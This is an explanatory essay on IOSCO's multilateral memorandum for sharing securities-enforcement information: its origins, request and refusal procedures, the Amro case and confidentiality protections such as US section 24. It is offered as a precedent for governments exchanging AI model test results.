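# IOSCO's multilateral memorandum on sharing enforcement information, as a precedent for exchanging AI model access and test results

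## Why securities regulators needed a shared agreement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the public agencies that police markets in shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else). In May 2002 it adopted the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation and the Exchange of Information (MMoU). Under the MMoU, these agencies obtain confidential information for one another's investigations of suspected breaches of securities law. The MMoU is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations, but 129 regulators had qualified and signed by its twentieth anniversary (IOSCO 2022).

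A securities regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), typically licenses brokers and fund managers, decides what companies must tell investors, and pursues fraud, market manipulation and insider trading (trading on important information that the public does not yet have). Part of this work is supervision, which means routinely monitoring firms before anyone suspects a breach. The MMoU is for enforcement, which starts from a suspicion and needs evidence that will stand up in a hearing or a court.

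IOSCO took its present form in 1983, growing out of a regional organisation for the Americas, and began admitting regulators from elsewhere a year later. The legal scholar Janet Austin notes in *The Power and Influence of IOSCO in Formulating and Enforcing Securities Regulations* (2015) that it was not created by treaty and has no formal status in international law. It is a non-profit organisation domiciled in Spain and funded by its members, which are agencies rather than states. Its influence comes from how much of the market its members regulate, which is more than 95% of the world's securities markets by IOSCO's own figure.

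Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), a regulator that needs records from abroad (the requesting authority) writes to its counterpart there (the requested authority), which uses its own legal powers to get them. The memorandum allows the requesting authority to use the material for the purposes given in its request and for related ones such as a prosecution (the permissible uses). Any other use needs the requested authority's consent. The requesting authority must otherwise keep the material confidential, unless it faces a legally enforceable demand, such as a court order or subpoena. Before a regulator may sign, its peers check that its national law lets it do all this (screening). A regulator that lacks some of the powers but commits to seeking them can go on a public list attached to the memorandum's Appendix B. Since 2017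 a successor, the Enhanced MMoU, has added tools including access to audit papers and telephone records and the power to compel attendance at interviews. The older agreement remains in force alongside it, as Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, explains in *IOSCO EMMOU*.

### Evidence on the wrong side of a border

Suppose someone buys a large number of options on a company's shares a few days before another company announces a takeover of it. An investigator uses the exchange's data to trace the trade to a broker. The broker's client is a bank in a second country, which placed the order for a company in a third. Only that company's own records, or a registry in that country, show who controls it. This person is the beneficial owner, who profits from the trade regardless of whose name is on the account. The investigator needs every link in this chain to bring a case, but the power to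 demand documents comes from a national statute, and a bank or registry in another country can usually ignore a demand made under it.

The records IOSCO lists in the MMoU follow this chain closely: records good enough to reconstruct each trade, including money moving in and out of bank and brokerage accounts; records of the account holder, price, time and broker; and information on who owns or controls a company. A case from 2001 shows how much can depend on one link. Somebody had traded in Ralston Purina, a US company, before Nestlé announced it would buy the company. According to the *International Affairs* chapter of the SEC's annual report for that year, the authorities in Guernsey helped the SEC get trading records that identified the accounts' beneficial owners.

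Fraudsters can also spread a scheme across countries deliberately. In a suit against Millennium Financial, the SEC alleged that the firm had sold bogus "pre-IPO" shares (shares in companies supposedly about to list on an exchange) to investors in at least 20 countries. Its offices in Singapore, Mexico, Switzerland and Brazil were fronts that forwarded mail and calls, and its customers' money passed through banks in Guernsey, the British Virgin Islands, Hong Kong, Nevis, the Seychelles and the United States. According to the SEC's *International Affairs* chapter for 2002, the apparent purpose was to minimise the chance that any single country would have the grounds, or the motivation, to act. About ten foreign authorities helped, and the SEC filed its case within four months. So cooperation was possible without the MMoU, at least for a large agency with two decades of contacts.

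Often, though, the law forbids a foreign regulator to help even if it wants to. National secrecy and blocking laws stop regulators from collecting information or passing it abroad. Bank secrecy is the standard example. The SEC faced it twice in 1981, when it suspected insider trading through Swiss banks ahead of two corporate deals involving St. Joe and Santa Fe. In the St. Joe case, it asked a federal court in New York to make a small Swiss bank name its customers. The bank answered that Swiss law forbade this, and it is a crime in Switzerland for a banker to break a client's confidence. The judge still fined the bank $50,000 for each day it withheld the names, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC*.

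### Two countries at a time

Existing treaties were poorly suited to securities cases. The 1977 treaty between the United States and Switzerland on mutual assistance in criminal matters took five years to negotiate. It required dual criminality: the conduct had to be a crime in both countries. Switzerland, like most countries then, did not prohibit insider trading, and when US authorities asked for help in the Santa Fe case in 1982, the Swiss Supreme Court rejected the request.

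That failure led to the SEC's first memorandum of understanding, with Switzerland, in August 1982. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC* defines such a memorandum as a non-binding agreement that sets out what the parties intend. The Swiss memorandum set out a procedure for requests but did not bind Swiss courts. The Swiss Bankers Association separately agreed that banks would have clients waive confidentiality and would hand over information when a proper request came through the Swiss government. Much of the memorandum's practical effect depended on this waiver, because the memorandum by itself could not override bank secrecy.

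More bilateral memoranda followed slowly. Gary Lynch, a former SEC enforcement director, recalled that foreign regulators saw them as "a one-way street" on which they would help the Americans. But a British official who took part in the talks recalled that Britain wanted the agreement and the SEC was not especially interested. The SEC Historical Society gives both accounts, and adds that while the SEC was asking other regulators for help, it could give them information only where the conduct would also have broken US law. Congress removed that limit in 1990.

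The bilateral memoranda varied a good deal. The one that the SEC (1986) signed with Japan's Securities Bureau named a contact person on each side and left further procedures to be negotiated if they proved necessary. Lawyers at the SEC (2004) explained in a training outline that they designed each memorandum around the foreign market and the foreign regulator's powers. Negotiating tailored terms taught each side what the other could do, but an investigator with a case in six countries might then have to work with six sets of terms. IOSCO has said that the bilateral network "proved cumbersome to use without an overarching framework to set the rules".

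The number of bilateral agreements needed also grows much faster than the number of regulators. For n regulators to each have an agreement with every other, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, because each regulator needs n − 1 and each agreement covers two regulators. Eight regulators need 28 agreements and 24 need 276. For 131 regulators, slightly more than had signed the MMoU by 2022, the total is 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515. A newcomer would then have to negotiate 131 more, whereas under a common text it signs once. According to the SEC's *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators*, the agency concluded enforcement agreements with 20 foreign jurisdictions between August 1982 and May 2002, about one a year. At that rate it would need about 130 years to cover the other 130 regulators.

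The figure of 8,515 is only a rough guide to the problem, because many pairs of regulators would seldom have had anything to ask each other, and a missing agreement did not rule out help. The SEC worked through informal contacts with Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, and its lawyers thought that a regulator's legal authority to obtain and provide information mattered most. If they were right, the shortage of agreements was the smaller problem. A common text would reduce negotiation, but it could not make a regulator share bank records if national law forbade it. Gaps still matter more than their number suggests, because a fraudster can choose where to bank, and the obvious choice is a pair of countries with no working channel between them.

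### The drafting of the MMoU

The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the approach, particularly that of the United States, which had until then preferred to negotiate for itself. Austin attributes the shift to concern that terrorists might have used the financial markets to fund themselves. On 12 October IOSCO announced a project team under Michel Prada, the head of the French regulator. IOSCO's *Creation of a Special Project Team* (2001) lists the team's three subjects: contingency planning, the identification of clients by securities firms, and wider sharing of information. The team was to examine whether regulators were able and willing to meet high standards for sharing information.

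The team wrote the MMoU, and IOSCO's Presidents' Committee endorsed it at the annual conference in Istanbul in May 2002, seven months later. This was much faster than the Swiss treaty, which took five years. One reason is that most of the substance already existed. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the provisions as a compilation of resolutions and agreements that members had already adopted.

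The sequence of those earlier texts explains what the drafters still had to solve. In a resolution of 1986 IOSCO's members called on one another for reciprocal assistance, but only "to the extent permitted by law", which left every secrecy law where it was. Further resolutions followed in 1989 and 1994. In 1991 the members agreed principles for bilateral memoranda, and these contain much of the later MMoU:

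- help even where the conduct would be legal in the country that receives the request;
- use of the regulator's full domestic powers to carry out a request;
- confidentiality for what it sends;
- a right for the recipient to use the material in enforcement.

According to the SEC lawyers, IOSCO's members had recognised by 1997 that they differed widely in their ability to keep, collect and share non-public information, and they passed a resolution on record-keeping and enforcement powers. IOSCO had by then spent more than a decade agreeing on how its members should help one another, but some members' laws still hindered this.

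The MMoU dealt with this by requiring signatories to have domestic law that permits sharing. In paragraph 6(b) they state that no domestic secrecy or blocking law should prevent them from collecting or providing the listed records, and screening checks this before they sign. The MMoU was also new in treating signatories equally, so a regulator no longer had to convince each of the others separately that it was worth an agreement. In the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Strengthens International Cooperation To Fight Illegal Securities And Derivatives Activities* (2003), IOSCO called it the first agreement of its kind in which a group of regulators undertook to share enforcement information with all other signatories on an equal basis.

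The September 11 attacks seem to have added more to the agreement's urgency than to its content. In the preamble, the signatories mention the growth of international trading before the attacks. The definitions cover ordinary securities offences, such as insider dealing and market manipulation, but not terrorism.

Despite the urgency, IOSCO did not attempt a treaty. In paragraph 6(a) of the MMoU, the signatories set out their "intent" and say they do not wish to create binding obligations or override domestic law. A regulator may refuse a request that would require it to break its own country's law. A non-binding agreement was probably the only kind IOSCO could reach so quickly. Many regulators cannot commit their states, and as Austin observes, negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow and may fail. Because the MMoU is not binding, no regulator can take another to court for failing to help.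 Whatever firmness the arrangement has comes from the binding national statutes examined during screening.

Few regulators were ready to sign at first. The SEC signed with the first group in autumn 2002, and IOSCO counts only eight signatories in the first year. Bilateral agreements continued in a smaller role. According to the SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance*, its staff now recommend negotiating one only where the foreign regulator can do more than the MMoU requires, such as compel testimony or gather phone records.

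### The same question for AI test results

A government body that tests advanced AI models, such as an AI safety institute, may get access to a model before its release. Its findings can contain the developer's trade secrets or describe ways around the model's safeguards. Another government may have good reason to want these findings, but the institute first needs to know whether the recipient can protect them from its own courts, freedom-of-information requests and other departments with different purposes. A promise of confidentiality is not enough, because the recipient may lack the legal power to keep it. In its memoranda of the 1980s, the SEC promised foreign regulators confidentiality, although the US Freedom of Information Act in many cases required it to make their documents public. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC knew of the conflict when it signed. It had no legal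 power to keep the promise until Congress changed the law in 1990.

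## How one regulator gets information from another

The MMoU sets out its procedure for requests in a few pages, mainly in paragraphs 6 to 9. A regulator writes directly to its counterpart abroad, and IOSCO's staff play no part in the exchange. Under paragraph 6(c), a regulator may still seek evidence by other routes, such as a bilateral memorandum or its own courts. Under paragraph 6(d), the agreement gives private persons no rights, so a trader whose bank records are about to be sent abroad cannot use the agreement to suppress them or challenge the request.

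### What a regulator can ask for

The simplest request is for something the requested authority already has in its files, such as a broker's licensing history or the findings of an old investigation, which it hands over under paragraph 9(a). It has to collect anything else. Paragraph 7(b) lists the trading, banking and ownership records described in the previous section, but the requested authority also undertakes to obtain "other information relevant to the request".

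The requesting authority can name the person who should produce the documents, and that person need not be a licensed firm but can be, for example, an accountant or a company-formation agent. This is a wide commitment, because a securities regulator usually has its strongest powers over the firms it licenses. The commitment to share ownership information is narrower. It covers only companies organised in the requested authority's own country, so an investigator who finds a foreign company behind an account then has to write to that company's home regulator.

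A regulator can also ask its counterpart to question anyone involved in the conduct, directly or indirectly, or anyone who holds useful information, and to take testimony under oath where local law permits. The memorandum uses softer wording here than for documents: the requested authority "will require" the production of records but only "will seek" answers from witnesses. It also describes the assistance as "taking or compelling" a statement. A regulator that can invite a witness to talk but cannot force one to appear therefore seems to meet the standard, which helps explain why the Enhanced MMoU added a power to compel attendance.

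### Helping with somebody else's case

Under paragraph 7(c), a regulator may not refuse help because the conduct would be lawful in its own country. Switzerland refused an American request in the Santa Fe case for this reason. Most countries now ban insider trading, but their bans differ. One may cover only a company's own officers, while another also covers a friend who gets a tip from an officer. If help depended on matching offences, regulators would start each request by arguing about whether their laws matched, and a careful fraudster would keep the account in the country with the narrowest ban. Paragraph 12(b) supports the rule by having the two regulators define their terms according to the law of the requesting authority's country, unless that would take the requested authority beyond its legal powers.

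A regulator must also be able to help a foreign authority when it has no stake of its own in the matter. If nobody has broken its law and no local investor has lost money, a regulator whose statute lets it investigate only domestic breaches has no legal basis for demanding records from a local bank. IOSCO covers this in the questionnaire that applicants answer before they may sign. Question 5 asks which of their laws let them assist a foreign authority "regardless of whether you have an independent interest in the matter". The question cites paragraph 7 as the source of this requirement, although the paragraph does not contain this wording.

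Together, these rules mean that a signatory uses its compulsory powers to help other countries' investigations. This is probably the most demanding part of the agreement. The requested authority devotes staff time to the request and uses coercive powers on its own residents, and in return it gets only the expectation of similar help later.

### Making and carrying out a request

A request goes in writing to the contact office that each signatory has named. Paragraph 8 sets out what it must contain:

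- the facts behind the investigation and the purpose of the request;
- the help wanted, and why it would be useful;
- anything the requesting authority knows about who has the material or where it is;
- any special precautions needed in collecting it;
- the laws that somebody may have broken.

In urgent cases, a regulator can make its request by telephone or fax and then send a signed original. The MMoU sets no deadline for an answer. The standard form has a space for the "desired time for a reply", but the requested authority does not promise to meet it.

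Unless the two regulators arrange otherwise, the requested authority gathers the material itself, under its own procedures. Without a treaty there is little alternative, because a foreign investigator has no authority to demand anything from a local bank. The bank and its customer also keep whatever protections local law gives them. However, the requesting authority has to depend on officials who know the case only from a letter and who may collect evidence in a form its own courts dislike. It can reduce this problem by stating the form it prefers. Where local law allows, it can also send someone to attend an interview and supply questions for the witness.

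### Grounds for refusal

Paragraph 6(e) gives four grounds on which a regulator may refuse:

- Answering would require it to break its own country's law.
- Its country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same persons on the same facts, or has already imposed final punishment on them for the same charges. The requesting authority can overcome this by showing that the sanctions it seeks would be of a different kind or would not duplicate the first ones.
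- The request does not follow the terms of the MMoU.
- Refusal serves the public interest or an essential national interest.

Screening should keep out regulators whose secrecy or blocking laws would stop them from helping, so the exception for domestic law should be narrower in practice than it looks. The exception matters more when the law changes after a regulator has signed, in which case paragraph 12(a) calls for consultation.

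The public-interest ground for refusing a request is harder to limit, because the MMoU does not define it and no court or arbitrator can decide whether a regulator has used it honestly. A regulator that refuses must give its reasons and consult the requesting authority, but it can still give a weak reason. Any further pressure comes from the other signatories, which can examine a member that stops cooperating.

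Cost and staff shortages are not among the four grounds for refusing a request. If answering a request looks likely to be expensive, the regulators consult about it under paragraph 12(b), but the MMoU does not specify who should pay.

Paragraph 13 covers information that nobody has requested. Signatories undertake to make "all reasonable efforts" to pass on whatever they consider likely to help another signatory. For example, a regulator inspecting a broker might notice trades that look like manipulation of a foreign market, and the foreign regulator cannot request a file it does not know about. This is a weaker promise than the one to answer requests, because the regulator with the information judges both what is useful and how much effort is reasonable. A failure is also harder to detect than an unanswered request, because there is no letter on file and the other regulator may not know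 the information exists. The questionnaire mentions unsolicited help only once, in a question about how the applicant's law would keep it confidential.

### An insider-dealing request on paper

IOSCO provides a request form in Appendix C of the MMoU. The options trade from the previous section, with some invented details, shows how an investigator would use it.

A food company is listed in country A, and its shares trade at $36. On 9 March somebody buys call options on 200,000 of the shares, which give the right to buy them at $40 each. The options cost $0.50 a share, or $100,000. On 14 March a rival announces a takeover bid and the shares jump to $49. The options are now worth at least $9 a share, or $1.8 million, so the buyer has made about $1.7 million in five days. The broker in A knows only that its client was a bank in country B.

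A's regulator first writes to B's regulator. The bank's records show that the account belongs to Larch Holdings, a company organised in country C, and that the $100,000 came from another bank there. A's regulator therefore writes to C's regulator as well.

| Part of the form | Request to B | Request to C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and chronology | Options bought on 9 March through a bank in B; bid announced on 14 March; the affected market is in A | The same, with Larch Holdings as the account holder |
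| How the information will help | The broker in A cannot say who was behind the order | The director named in the bank's file may be acting for somebody else |
| Material wanted | Account-opening papers, statements, the order, and payments in and out | Records of who owns and controls Larch; records of the account that sent the $100,000 |
| Period | January to April | From the date Larch was set up |
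| Details for finding it | Time, size and reference number of the order | Larch's registration number and the number of the paying account |
| Special precautions | Collect the records without alerting the customer | The same, for the agent that set up Larch |
| Earlier requests in the matter | None | Date of the request to B |
| Law | A's ban on insider dealing, and how the purchase may have breached it | The same |

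C's regulator finds that Larch belongs to the sister of a lawyer who worked on the bid. A now knows who made the money, but it still has to show that the lawyer told his sister about the bid and that she traded because of it. It sends C a further request for a statement from her, with a list of questions and a note that one of A's investigators would like to attend.

Suppose that C's law bans only a company's own officers from such trading. C's regulator must still help, under paragraph 7(c), even though neither the lawyer nor his sister has broken any law of C. If C instead had a wider ban and had already begun to prosecute the sister over the same options, its regulator could refuse, unless A's regulator showed that it wanted a different remedy, such as an order to repay the profit. If Larch belonged to another company in a fourth country, A's regulator would have to make a new request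 there.

An investigator must explain in detail on the request form how each document relates to a suspected breach, which discourages requests for all of a bank's records. But the authority receiving the request sees only the investigator's side of the case, and an English court had to decide how far the authority should check that account.

### The Amro case

In April 2006 the SEC sued Andreas Badian and others in New York, alleging that in 2001 they had driven down the share price of Sedona, a US company, by short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). Badian acted for Rhino, an unregistered advisory firm whose client Amro had lent Sedona $2.5 million. Amro could convert the debt into shares, and would receive more of them if the price was lower.

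On 24 July 2009, about five weeks before the deadline for collecting evidence, the SEC asked Britain's regulator, then the Financial Services Authority (FSA), for documents held by Goodman Jones, a London accountancy firm. It relied on the MMoU and a 1991 bilateral memorandum. The request covered all documents since 2000 or earlier relating to Rhino, Amro, another Rhino client called Creon, and a list of associated companies.

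The Court of Appeal's *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA & Ors* (2010) gives an unusually full account of what happened next. FSA staff telephoned the SEC on the Monday to ask how Goodman Jones was involved, why the SEC wanted papers on Creon when its published complaint did not mention the company, how the associated companies fitted in, and why the request covered such a long period. The SEC replied by email the next day that Creon appeared to have engaged in the same kind of fraud and that the papers would help prove a pattern of conduct. Goodman Jones said its duty of confidentiality to clients prevented it from helping voluntarily, and suggested the FSA use its statutory powers. The FSA appointed two investigators, who ordered the firm to produce the documents on 4 August.

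The FSA's internal assessment illustrates the rule on independent interest. Staff noted that the conduct was limited to the United States and involved no British entities, and that they did not know whether it had affected anyone in Britain. They recommended helping anyway, because of the public interest in mutual assistance between regulators. The British statute did not require them to do so. It allowed the FSA to weigh factors such as the importance of the case to people in the United Kingdom and whether the foreign law had a close British parallel. A signatory's own law can therefore allow it to consider points that the MMoU does not accept as reasons for refusing.

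The New York defendants twice asked their court to make the SEC withdraw the request, and the court declined both times. Amro and Creon had more success in London, where on 28 August Mr Justice Collins quashed both the investigators' appointment and the demand for documents. He accepted that the FSA could generally rely on what a foreign regulator told it, but held that, because this request was meant to support a particular lawsuit, the FSA should not have gone beyond the allegations in that lawsuit. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the ruling as apparently the first real challenge to a near assumption in Britain that the FSA would help whenever the SEC asked.

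The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in February 2010. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the FSA had no duty to check a foreign regulator's view of its own law or its need for the documents. Whether the documents would be useful in New York was a question for the New York court. The FSA was not bound to grant the request, but it had done enough by asking sensible questions and receiving sensible answers. The investigators needed only to reasonably consider the documents relevant, which he called "a relatively low hurdle".

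Amro and Creon had also argued that the SEC's request did not comply with the two memoranda. The court held that this made no difference, because only the statute set conditions for using the FSA's powers. This is consistent with paragraph 6(d) of the MMoU, under which private persons cannot use the agreement to block a request. It also shows that the agreement has little legal weight by itself. The FSA could compel Goodman Jones because of an Act of Parliament, and under the same memorandum the result could be the opposite in a country with a stricter statute.

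Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *The FSA and Requests for Assistance from Overseas Regulators*, concluded that the scope for challenging the FSA over such requests was "extremely limited". Accountants were unhappy because, according to Accountancy Age's *The long arm of the regulators* (2010), foreign regulators could now ask for documents "for the most speculative of reasons" and the profession would bear the cost. The complaint has some merit, since under the judgment neither the FSA nor an English court has to test the foreign regulator's case. But the targets could object in New York, and did. Even an unsuccessful challenge can help a target by delaying disclosure. The SEC had wanted the documents by the end of August 2009, and it took another six months to establish that the FSA could demand the full set.

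### Supervision under separate agreements

The MMoU is designed for cases where someone may have broken the law, as the form's questions about suspected misconduct show. A supervisor who wants to know whether a foreign bank's trading arm has enough capital has no suspected misconduct to report. An AI safety institute that tests each new model would face the same problem, because its work is closer to supervision than to enforcement.

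Regulators cover routine supervision in other memoranda, most of them bilateral. The SEC lists its supervisory arrangements separately from its enforcement ones, and in January 2026 the supervisory list included agreements with 30 jurisdictions on asset management alone. In 2022, IOSCO's Asia-Pacific Regional Committee (APRC) produced a regional agreement, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding for Supervisory Cooperation*. It borrows much of its structure from the MMoU, but its signatories promise less. Their help is subject to their "resource capacities" as well as their laws, so a regulator can cite a lack of staff. They "may" send unsolicited information, whereas MMoU signatories undertake to make reasonable efforts to do so. No clause stops them from refusing a request because the conduct is lawful in their own jurisdiction, and they have no general duty to explain a refusal.

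In other respects the Asia-Pacific agreement goes further than the MMoU. Signatories can ask about a firm's financial condition, or about the record of its directors when it applies for a licence abroad. They can also arrange visits to a firm's premises in another country, normally with 30 days' notice. They always consult the local regulator first and may need its consent.

The SEC can see some French firms' books without going through a French regulator. In 2021 it signed an agreement with the French markets regulator, the AMF, and the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, covering French firms that deal in certain derivatives in the United States. Under the SEC, AMF and ACPR's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation, Cooperation and the Exchange of Information* (2021), the SEC asks the firm directly, and the firm has to agree to this as a condition of registering in the United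 States. If the firm refuses, the French authorities help resolve the problem. SEC staff can also inspect the firm in France, accompanied by French officials. The regulators expect to cooperate mostly through informal consultations, and they agree to try to warn each other of events that could seriously harm a firm.

Even this arrangement depends on domestic law. A 1968 French act restricts the sharing of economic, commercial and technical information, and France also has rules on professional secrecy. A 2019 law made an exception to both for banks and investment firms. Without such an exception, a French firm might have had to choose between breaking French law and losing its American registration.

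Both agreements restrict the use of supervisory material in enforcement. An Asia-Pacific regulator that finds signs of fraud in material it received for supervision must make an additional request, following MMoU or Enhanced MMoU procedures, before using it to bring a case. Under the Franco-American agreement, the requirements depend on where the material came from. If another regulator supplied it, the recipient must give notice and then follow the MMoU's terms. If it came directly from a firm, the recipient must also send a request under the MMoU. These restrictions seem meant to stop regulators from using routine inspections to get around the conditions on enforcement requests, although the Franco-American agreement states that nothing in it impedes a regulator's ability to enforce its own laws.

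On 20 October 2026 the SEC and France's AMF announced another supervisory memorandum, covering investment advisers, investment companies and investment service providers that operate in both countries. According to EconoTimes' *SEC and French AMF agree framework for cross-border fund supervision* (2026), the SEC said that in light of the agreement it would process new and pending applications from French asset managers to register as advisers in the United States. A year earlier, when Québec's regulator signed a supervisory memorandum with Hong Kong's SFC, the SFC added Québec to its list of acceptable inspection regimes, which AMF Québec (2025) said would make it easier for Québec's portfolio managers to serve funds authorised in Hong Kong. Supervisory memoranda can thus come with better access to foreign markets for a country's firms, which the MMoU does not offer.

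## How shared information is kept confidential

B's regulator loses control of the Larch Holdings bank file once it sends the file to A's regulator. The file names a customer and shows her payments, which a bank in B would normally have to keep secret. A's regulator answers to different courts and works alongside prosecutors and tax officials, and the public may have a right to see its records. Paragraphs 10 and 11 of the MMoU limit what A's regulator may do with the file and who else may see it.

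### Permissible uses

A's regulator may use the file for the purpose it gave in its request and for anything "within the general framework" of that purpose. Under paragraph 10(a), these uses include civil or administrative proceedings, a criminal prosecution, and surveillance by an exchange or industry body that oversees the trading in question. The regulator may also use the file to investigate a more general charge that applies to the same violation. For example, if its request cited the ban on insider dealing, it could also pursue a general fraud charge over the same options, provided that it administers the law behind that charge.

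The purpose stated on the request form determines how the requesting regulator can later use the information. The form also has a space for uses beyond the MMoU's terms, so a regulator that foresees one can raise it when it makes the request.

The MMoU allows shared information to be used in enforcement proceedings that are open to the public. The requesting regulator can have bank statements read out in court, after which the regulator that sent them cannot keep them secret. This is hard to avoid in an agreement about evidence, since a document that nobody may show to the judge or the defendant is of little use in a trial. A regulator should therefore not send anything under the MMoU that it could never accept seeing in public. It can refuse a request on public-interest grounds, but only before it sends the material.

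Paragraph 10(a) of the MMoU also lets A's regulator pass the file to a prosecutor without asking again, although a country willing to help a foreign agency fine one of its residents might be reluctant to help send her to prison. American practice depends on this permission. Lawyers at the SEC wrote in 2004 that the agency requires foreign authorities to accept that it will share their material with the Justice Department and other US regulators as necessary, because the department often runs a criminal investigation alongside the SEC's civil one.

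Any other use needs the sender's consent under paragraph 10(b). Suppose A's tax office hears that Larch's owner made $1.7 million on the options and declared none of it. The MMoU does not cover tax law, so A's regulator would seem to need permission from B's regulator before handing over the file for a tax case. The MMoU sets no criteria for consent, so B's regulator can refuse for any reason.

The rules are less clear for information that nobody requested. Paragraph 10(a), which lists the permitted uses, applies to material supplied "in response to a request". If B's regulator had noticed the suspicious account and sent the file unprompted, A's regulator would have to keep the file confidential under paragraph 11(a), but no clause lists what it could use the file for. The safe course would be for A's regulator to ask B's regulator which uses it allows, or to send a formal request for the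 same file.

### Secrecy of the request

Paragraph 11(a) requires both regulators to keep the request, its contents and any consultations about it confidential. Larch's owner could move her money if she learned of the request too early. A request also contains accusations against people who have not been charged, some of whom will turn out to be innocent.

The one exception is that B's regulator may reveal that A's regulator has made a request, but not its contents, if it cannot carry out the request otherwise. For example, a bank might want to know why a regulator with no case of its own is demanding a customer's file. B's regulator must consult A's regulator before revealing the request.

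Litigation can expose far more, because a court that hears a challenge to a regulator will usually explain its decision in public. When Amro and Creon challenged the FSA in London, the Court of Appeal's published judgment described the SEC's request, the FSA's follow-up questions and even the FSA's internal assessment of whether to help.

### Exchanges and industry bodies

In many countries, exchanges and brokers' associations enforce some market rules. IOSCO calls these bodies self-regulatory organisations. A's regulator may want to show the bank file to the exchange where the options traded, because the exchange's surveillance staff can look for similar trades.

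Before passing the material to an exchange, the requesting authority must ensure that the exchange can keep it confidential and will continue to do so, will use it only for permissible purposes, and will not use it "for competitive advantage" (paragraph 11(c)). The last condition is needed because self-regulatory bodies have commercial interests. An exchange competes with other exchanges for business, and an association of brokers may consist of rivals of the firm under investigation. The shared file could show them who a competitor's clients are and how it handles their orders.

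A's regulator is responsible for all this because the exchange has not signed the MMoU. The MMoU has no matching clause for prosecutors, so B's regulator has to rely on whatever secrecy rules bind prosecutors in A, and on A's regulator to choose sensibly what to give them.

### After a regulator leaves

A signatory can leave the MMoU with 30 days' notice, and IOSCO can also end a signatory's participation. In either case, paragraph 16(d) requires the former signatory to treat the information it has received as confidential indefinitely. Without this rule, a regulator could collect other countries' files and then leave to escape the conditions attached to them.

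The clause refers to the confidentiality rules in paragraph 11 but not to the limits on use in paragraph 10, so a former signatory that wanted to use an old file internally for a new purpose would have no express duty to ask for consent. The other signatories could also no longer threaten it with expulsion, their main sanction. The authority that sent the file would depend almost entirely on the law of the former signatory's country.

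### Legally enforceable demands

Others may also request the file, such as a journalist, an investor suing over the same trades, or a parliamentary committee. If the demand is legally enforceable, paragraph 11(b) requires A's regulator to notify B's regulator before complying and to assert any available legal exemptions or privileges. If these fail, A's regulator may hand over the file.

The warning gives B's regulator a chance to object or to explain its own law to the court in A. However, the MMoU sets no minimum notice period and gives B's regulator no veto. It also has no provision for a secret order that forbids A's regulator to tell anyone about the demand. In that case, domestic law would prevail.

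The main weakness is that A's regulator can only use the exemptions "available" under A's law. A judge in A applies A's statutes, and a non-binding memorandum does not create an exemption from them. Suppose a newspaper requests the bank file under A's freedom-of-information act, and no exemption in the act fits. A's regulator would warn B and argue against disclosure, but it would lose and have to release the file. The newspaper could then print the customer's bank records, even though the regulator had kept all its promises under paragraph 11. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU) Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, for this reason, IOSCO asks applicants what protections they could use against such demands.

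### The shield in US law

The SEC was in roughly this position in the 1980s because of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Section 24(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 counts any document the SEC obtains, from whatever source, as a "record" under FOIA. The public can therefore request a bank file from abroad as soon as it reaches the SEC. FOIA has exemptions, including one for some law-enforcement records, but a foreign regulator could not be sure that one of them would apply.

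According to the SEC lawyers' outline, the agency sought a change in the law because FOIA could make foreign regulators wary of sharing information. In November 1990, Congress passed the International Securities Enforcement Cooperation Act, which added section 24(d). Since then it has changed only a cross-reference in the subsection. The SEC "shall not be compelled to disclose" records from a foreign securities authority if both of these conditions hold:

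- the foreign authority has determined in good faith, and told the SEC, that public disclosure would violate the laws that apply to it;
- the SEC obtained the records under a memorandum of understanding, or under a procedure it has authorised for administering or enforcing the securities laws.

Records that the SEC receives under the MMoU meet the condition about how it obtained them, because the MMoU is a memorandum of understanding. The MMoU creates no legal obligations, but it has this legal effect in the United States because Congress gave it one.

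The condition about foreign law is harder to meet. B's regulator needs a law that lets it give the file to the SEC but forbids it to publish the file. It cannot send anything if its secrecy law is too strict, and without a secrecy law it cannot truthfully tell the SEC that publication would be illegal. B's regulator only has to reach this view in good faith and state it, and the SEC does not have to prove what B's law says. This should spare American judges from interpreting a foreign secrecy law each time someone requests a file.

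Section 24(d) protects the SEC from being forced to disclose a foreign record, but does not forbid the SEC from choosing to release one. Section 24(b) makes it unlawful for the SEC's members and employees to reveal information that the agency has decided to treat as confidential, or to use it for personal benefit.

Section 24(g) makes two exceptions to the shield in section 24(d). The SEC may not use the shield to withhold information from Congress, or to defy a court order in a case that the SEC or the US government has brought. If the SEC sued Larch's owner and the court ordered it to show her the file from B, it would have to comply. The second exception is probably unavoidable, because a court could hardly let the government rely on evidence that the accused may not examine.

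The table shows how the MMoU and section 24 would work together if A were the United States and B's regulator had stated that its law forbids publication.

| Who wants the bank file | Under the MMoU | Under section 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A federal prosecutor in the same case | Permissible use, with no further consent | The SEC may pass it on |
| The exchange where the options traded | Permissible use, once the SEC has made sure the exchange will protect the file | The SEC may pass it on |
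| A journalist, under FOIA | The SEC notifies B and claims an exemption | The SEC can refuse |
| An investor with a subpoena in a private lawsuit | The SEC notifies B and claims an exemption | On the wording of 24(d), the SEC can refuse |
| The defendant, with a court order in the SEC's own lawsuit | Use in an enforcement case is permissible | No protection |
| A congressional committee | The SEC notifies B if the demand is legally enforceable | No protection |

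The 1990 act also made it easier for the SEC to send information abroad. Under section 24(c), the SEC can give its non-public files to a foreign authority that shows a need for them and provides suitable assurances of confidentiality. The SEC could now sign memoranda on its own that were as broad as many of the mutual-assistance treaties that require the Senate's consent. Michael Mann recalled in an SEC Historical Society interview that the SEC wrote side letters with the Justice Department, and that Congress received assurances about how the agreements would work.

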